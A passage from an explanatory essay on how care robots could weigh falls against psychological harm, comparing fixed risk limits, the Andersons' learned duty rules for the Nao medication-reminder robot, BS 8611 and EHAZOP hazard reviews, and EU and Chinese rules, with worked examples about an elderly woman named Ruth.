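P(fall | a) ≤ 2.5% and P(psychological injury | a) ≤ 1%

The table takes the falls and totals from the first kitchen calculation and adds invented chances of psychological injury.

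| Action | Chance of a fall | Chance of psychological injury | Total | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5% | 0.5% | −5 | No |
| Warn her | 3% | 0.4% | −3.5 | No |
| Wake the daughter | 2% | 0.5% | −5 | Yes |
| Block the doorway | 1% | 2% | −7 | No |

The sum alone favoured the warning. The limits leave only waking the daughter, although its total is 1.5 points worse.

Near a limit, a small change in risk can reverse the robot's choice. Suppose the designers raise the limit for falls to 3%, so the warning just qualifies. The next night Ruth is wearing socks, which only raises her chance of falling after a warning to 3.1%. The warning's total drops only from −3.5 to −3.6, but the robot now wakes her daughter. No robot can estimate the chance of a fall to a tenth of a percentage point, so errors in the estimate could determine whether the daughter is woken. The designers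 could have the robot repeat last night's choice unless the estimate moves by at least half a percentage point, but this would only reduce the switching, not prevent it.

A limit also implies an exchange rate between falls and distress. Lowering the limit from 3% to 2% replaces the warning with waking the daughter, which prevents one fall in a hundred nights and adds 2.5 points of distress every night. This is worthwhile only if a fall is at least as bad as 250 points of distress, not 100. Designers who set the limit at 2% are therefore implicitly judging a fall to be that bad.

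If the limit for falls were 0.5%, no action would qualify, and without a backup rule the robot would be stuck like Herbie. A limit on each night's risk can also let danger build up. A 2% chance of a fall each night becomes a 64% chance of at least one fall over fifty such nights, and a year of blocked doorways could destroy Ruth's confidence even if no single night came near the limit for psychological injury. Designers can limit the risk over a year instead, but then the robot has to forecast a year ahead.

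Some planning programs use limits that don't specify a level of risk. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) formalises a "do-no-harm" principle, which allows a plan only if it causes nothing bad. In the paper's trolley problem test, pulling the lever kills one person and saves five, so the utilitarian principle requires it but the do-no-harm principle forbids it. In the kitchen, the do-no-harm principle would let the robot stand by while Ruth fell, because the robot wouldn't have caused the fall.

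Both principles also judge outcomes by the facts that hold when the plan ends. If the robot startles Ruth and she has calmed down by the time she is back in bed, her fright doesn't count. To include it, a designer would have to add a lasting fact such as "Ruth was frightened tonight".

The advantage of such a program is that it can explain its decisions. It can identify the bad fact that ruled out a plan, and a user can ask why the robot chose one plan over another and see how the two differ morally. Krarup and colleagues report that these explanations helped participants in a user study understand the robot's principles.

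### The medication-reminder robot

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson worked on Jeremy, the program that adds up pleasure, before turning to the philosopher W. D. Ross's theory of duties. In this theory, a duty such as keeping a promise is binding unless a stronger duty overrides it in the particular case. Ross gave no general rule for deciding which duty is stronger, so the Andersons had a program called GenEth learn one from cases on which ethicists agree.

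The Andersons put the learned rule into Nao, a small humanoid robot that reminds a patient to take medication. If the patient refuses, Nao can accept the refusal, remind the patient again, or email an overseer, usually a doctor. According to the Andersons' 2010 *Scientific American* article "Robot Be Good", the doctor enters beforehand when the medicine is due, the most harm that missing it could do, how long that harm would take to develop, the most good the medicine could do, and how long before that good is lost.

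Nao uses these entries to calculate how far each action satisfies or violates three duties. Anderson and Anderson's *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents* gives the ranges as −1 to +1 for minimising harm, −2 to +2 for maximising benefit, and −1 to +1 for respecting autonomy. In one of its examples, a patient refuses a medicine that would prevent harm. Notifying the overseer scores +1 on harm and −1 on autonomy, and not notifying scores −1 on harm and +1 on autonomy. Preventing harm matters more in this case, so GenEth learns that a gain of two levels on harm can justify a loss of two levels on autonomy.

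Under the rule that GenEth learned, Nao should notify the overseer if at least one of these conditions holds:

- Notifying is at least one level better on harm.
- Notifying is at least three levels better on benefit.
- Notifying is no more than one level worse on harm, three levels worse on benefit and one level worse on autonomy.

Suppose the medicine would only make the patient a little more comfortable. Notifying scores +1 on benefit and −1 on autonomy, and not notifying scores the reverse. Notifying is therefore two levels better on benefit and two levels worse on autonomy. That gain is too small, and the loss too large, to justify notifying, so Nao accepts the refusal. If the doctor has instead entered that the patient will be in serious pain by noon, the harm score changes as noon approaches, and Nao eventually sends the email.

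This rule differs from a sum because one level of harm decides the outcome, whatever the effect on autonomy. But each level can still depend on a sum. The Andersons initially combined a duty's intensity, its duration and the number of people affected into a single score, so somebody has to weigh an hour's pain against a week's discomfort before the rule applies.

The condition about small losses can make such a rule fail in a new situation. Suppose notifying the doctor would humiliate the patient, which counts as one level of harm, and would bring no benefit and reduce autonomy by one level. Notifying is worse on two duties and better on none, but it meets the condition, so Nao would notify the doctor under the rule as written. GenEth keeps its rules as general as its training cases allow, and presumably no training case resembled this one. To include humiliation in the harm score, a designer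 would have to add cases about it and retrain the program.

### Where distress enters

A patient's distress hardly affects the medication-reminder robot's decisions. The robot counts pain and discomfort that result from missing the medicine, and it would also count anxiety if the doctor included it. But it counts a patient's shame at being reported only as lost autonomy, and by the same amount however upset the patient is.

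The Andersons' imagined successor, a care home robot called EthEl, does respond to distress. When a distressed resident asks it to fetch a nurse, EthEl interrupts its rounds because ignoring her would violate the duty to prevent harm. EthEl doesn't need to detect her distress because she has announced it. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), the Andersons discuss a patient who asks a care robot for a fourth glass of wine. His doctor may have told the robot to contact her if he starts drinking heavily, because that would be a sign of depression. In this case too, the robot relies on a person's psychological knowledge and only has to work out when to act.

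*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes a later system that connects GenEth to a simulator. In it, Nao chooses among six actions, such as charging itself or reminding a patient, and its duties include keeping commitments and preventing immobility. The system can justify a choice by comparing two actions duty by duty. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) simulates a similar dilemma, in which the robot can give a follow-up reminder that appeals to the resident's wellbeing but leaves the decision to them.

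The Andersons propose testing such robots by checking whether their choices match an ethicist's. This would show whether GenEth had learned the ethicists' judgements, but not whether patients felt better as a result.

### Agreement given beforehand

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) object to any reliance on ethicists' intuitions. They cite evidence that professionals' intuitions are no better than other people's, though they acknowledge that the review they cite examined ethicists' behavior rather than their judgments about cases. They also doubt that a score can represent autonomy. Suppose a company could please 10,000 shareholders by having an innocent manager sent to prison. If each shareholder gains one point, the violation of her autonomy must count as −10,001 to rule out imprisoning her, but with only one shareholder, −2 is enough. Hooker and Kim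 see no reason why her autonomy should be worth more when more people would profit from violating it. This objection is weaker against the Andersons' narrow ranges, which don't grow with the number of people affected, but it applies if designers include that number in the score.

By their own account, a robot violates someone's autonomy when it interferes with what she has decided to do, and her decision includes any conditions she attaches to it. If a man means to cross the road when no cars are coming, pulling him away from a car he hasn't seen doesn't interfere with his plan. If Ruth means to go to the kitchen only if the floor is dry, the robot can stop her when it detects a puddle. But if she knows that walking without her frame is risky and goes anyway, blocking the doorway violates her autonomy.

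Ruth can also agree to interference in advance. She might tell the robot to stop her on nights when she has taken a sleeping tablet. Hooker and Kim require that she understand what she is agreeing to and have a realistic alternative, so a clause in the robot's terms of sale wouldn't count.

Once the robot has excluded actions that violate autonomy or fail the consistency test, it should choose the remaining action with the highest expected utility. Humiliation is considered only at that last step. Ruth may hate having her daughter told about her night walks, but a preference is not a plan of action, so telling her daughter doesn't violate Ruth's autonomy. The robot would still need to put a number on how much Ruth hates it to calculate expected utility.

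### The British standard and a robot teddy bear

A design team can also look for psychological harm before anyone buys the robot, using the British standard BS 8611 as a guide. The 2016 edition defines an ethical harm as "anything likely to compromise psychological and/or societal and environmental ..." (quoted in Winfield and Winkle, *RoboTed*, 2020). An ethical hazard is a possible source of such harm, and the risk depends on how often people encounter the hazard and how severe it is. The edition describes 20 hazards, including deception, addiction and loss of trust, and suggests ways to reduce them.

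According to a summary on the standards website StandICT.eu, the 2016 edition also says that most bodily hazards create psychological hazards through fear and stress. A robot that might run over Ruth's foot would frighten her even if it never did. Making it safer should therefore reduce both harms, if she can tell it is safer. The blocked doorway is an exception because the protection against bodily harm causes the psychological harm.

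The British Standards Institution (BSI) withdrew *Robots and robotic devices* (2016) on 27 March 2023 and replaced it with a revised edition (2023). According to the new edition's description, the changes should help users identify ethical risks. The guide still covers psychological and social hazards, and it is advice for designers rather than a legal requirement.

Winfield and Winkle tried out this kind of assessment on RoboTed, an imaginary teddy bear that recognises a child's face, tells stories, chats over the internet and lets parents watch and speak through it. They listed five psychological hazards and rated each as high, medium or low:

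| Hazard | What might happen | Rating | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction | The child plays obsessively and neglects her family | Medium | Explore a function in which RoboTed "needs to sleep now" |
| Deception | She believes RoboTed has feelings for her | Medium | Avoid language that suggests feelings |
| Too much trust by the child | She can't tell whether her parents are listening | High | Notify her when they are, and use their own voices |
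| Too much trust by the parents | They rely on RoboTed to mind her | High | Remove the child-minding function |
| The uncanny valley, in which an almost lifelike machine disturbs people | She becomes afraid of it | Low | Use a cartoon voice and involve children in early trials |

The assessment changes the design without calculating a total. Removing the child-minding function works like a fixed limit, because Winfield and Winkle judge the risk and its consequences too great to accept and don't weigh them against the parents' convenience.

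But the remedies can conflict. A bear that "needs to sleep" encourages the child to think it gets tired, which works against the remedy for deception. Winfield and Winkle suggest giving RoboTed a crawling sound so that people don't trip over it, but the sound might terrify a child who hears it in a dark bedroom. The designers have to decide whether the sound does more good than harm, which again requires assigning weights to the benefits and harms.

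The ratings are also rough. Winfield and Winkle acknowledge that there are no agreed measures for hazards such as too much trust, and that cultural differences may make some people less vulnerable than others. They therefore advise design teams to involve a wide range of users, with help from psychologists or social scientists, rather than rely on their own judgement. A rating of "Medium" in their table is a starting point for trials with users, and a robot couldn't use it in a calculation because it isn't a number.

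### Asking "what if?"

Engineers use a method called HAZOP to find ways a chemical plant or other system might go wrong. *EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) adapts it to ethical hazards. Participants take a function of the robot and ask what would happen if it differed from what the user expects, using seven guide words: more, less, early, late, opposite, in addition and never. For the kitchen, a participant considering "early" might ask what happens if the robot starts blocking the doorway at nine in the evening, while Ruth is still up.

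Menon and colleagues tried the method on Ari, a humanoid robot with a touchscreen. They assumed that Ari would, among other functions, watch a person's face and activity for signs of loneliness and offer a video call to a relative. Prompted with the word "more", participants first thought of fairly obvious hazards, such as lost privacy and constant interruptions. They then imagined Ari wrongly inferring a negative feeling, which might lead the person to doubt her own feelings and conclude that she really was lonely. Menon and colleagues call this "erosion of confidence" and count it as one of two hazards missing from BS 8611. The other is that a person might come to associate company with unhappiness, because Ari always suggests it as a remedy.

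A robot that measured distress could easily mistake a contented person for a distressed one, and its later measurements might seem to confirm the mistake. If the robot tells a contented woman every evening that she seems lonely, she may eventually report loneliness, and the robot would record that it had been right.

The trial identified 21 applications of hazards, but its only participants were the five researchers who wrote the paper, and they also judged whether the method worked. They ran out of time before examining Ari's third function, reminding people to take their medication. They plan to repeat the exercise with a more diverse group.

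Other people do raise psychological hazards when researchers ask. In *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues held workshops with 22 people about robots that coach users in wellbeing. Participants worried mainly about psychological and emotional safety. For example, they worried that users might grow attached to a robot that can't return affection, or have to explain themselves again to a robot that no longer recognises them. Axelsson and colleagues add that the 2014 international standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, doesn't appear to cover this kind of safety.

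### What the law asks of makers

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and requires makers to reduce operators' discomfort, fatigue and physical and psychological stress to the minimum possible under the intended conditions of use. Where people share a space or interact with a machine, makers must also adapt to that situation their protection against dangerous contact and the psychological stress of the interaction. Machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must, where relevant, communicate their next actions in a way that operators can understand.

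These duties could require the robot to tell Ruth why it is standing in the doorway. But the regulation sets no numerical limit on stress and doesn't specify how much stress a maker may cause to prevent a fall. It also excludes many household appliances that fall under the EU's electrical-safety laws, so the maker of a home robot would first have to determine which rules apply.

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. They concern services that imitate a human personality and interact with people emotionally, which could include a talking home robot. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 would have required providers to:

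- assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and intervene in cases of extreme emotion or addiction;
- have a person take over the conversation if a user explicitly proposes suicide or self-harm, and contact a guardian or emergency contact;
- remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

The draft also banned services that imitate an elderly user's relatives, so a robot could not have comforted Maria by speaking as her dead husband.

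The draft's duty to assess emotions contrasts with European law, which restricts emotion recognition at work and in education. The duty also depends on detecting emotions accurately, which is difficult even with a wristband and a camera. The two-hour reminder is much easier to enforce because it needs only a clock, but it applies equally to a lonely man having his one good conversation of the week and to someone with an addiction.

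### New situations, different people and responsibility

The table compares the three approaches with the utilitarian sum.

| Approach | New situations | Individual differences | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | Gives an answer if it has probabilities and utilities | Can use each person's own figures | Designers must defend every figure |
| Fixed limits | Also need probabilities | Give everyone the same maximum risk | The robot can identify the limit that ruled an action out |
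| Learned duties | May extend the rule wrongly | Depend on what the doctor enters | The robot can cite duties and training cases |
| Design review | Misses whatever nobody imagined | Considers types of user, rarely one person | Leaves a record of hazards and decisions |

The sum is the most flexible of these, because a robot that learns something about Ruth can change a number without anyone writing a new rule. This flexibility also means Ruth can lose out to people who report more distress. Fixed limits protect stoical people better, since the same limit on risk applies to Ruth and her daughter whether or not Ruth complains. They serve Ellen badly if the limit on psychological injury is based on people like Ruth and stops the robot from blocking a doorway that Ellen wants blocked.

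None of these methods makes the robot responsible. The Andersons argue in *Towards a principle-based healthcare agent* that the human designers are responsible even for a robot that follows ethical principles. To establish what went wrong, investigators would need records of the robot's actions as well as its design. Winfield and Winkle recommend a secure data logger inside RoboTed that keeps the last few hours of data, in case the bear harms a child physically or psychologically. Those records would be enough to investigate a sudden fright, but not a fear of the kitchen that developed over six months.

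A designer can combine these methods. A design review could identify lasting fear as a hazard of blocking doorways, a fixed limit could cap the risk of that fear, and the robot could use a sum to choose among the remaining actions. For many of those choices, however, the robot would do better to ask a person.

Asking works best when the decision mainly affects the person answering, she understands the options, and the robot can ask in advance. In the earlier example of 100 robot owners, knowing each person's reaction to a blocked doorway raised the average gain from 1 point to 2.8. Asking is therefore worthwhile if people answer accurately and the question bothers each of them by less than 1.8 points, and the robot can use one answer for many nights. The robot can't wait for an answer when someone is having a stroke, and it shouldn't let Ruth alone decide how often her daughter has to get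 up. But it can ask them both over lunch what they would want it to do if Ruth set off for the kitchen without her walking frame, and ask again after the first night it happens.
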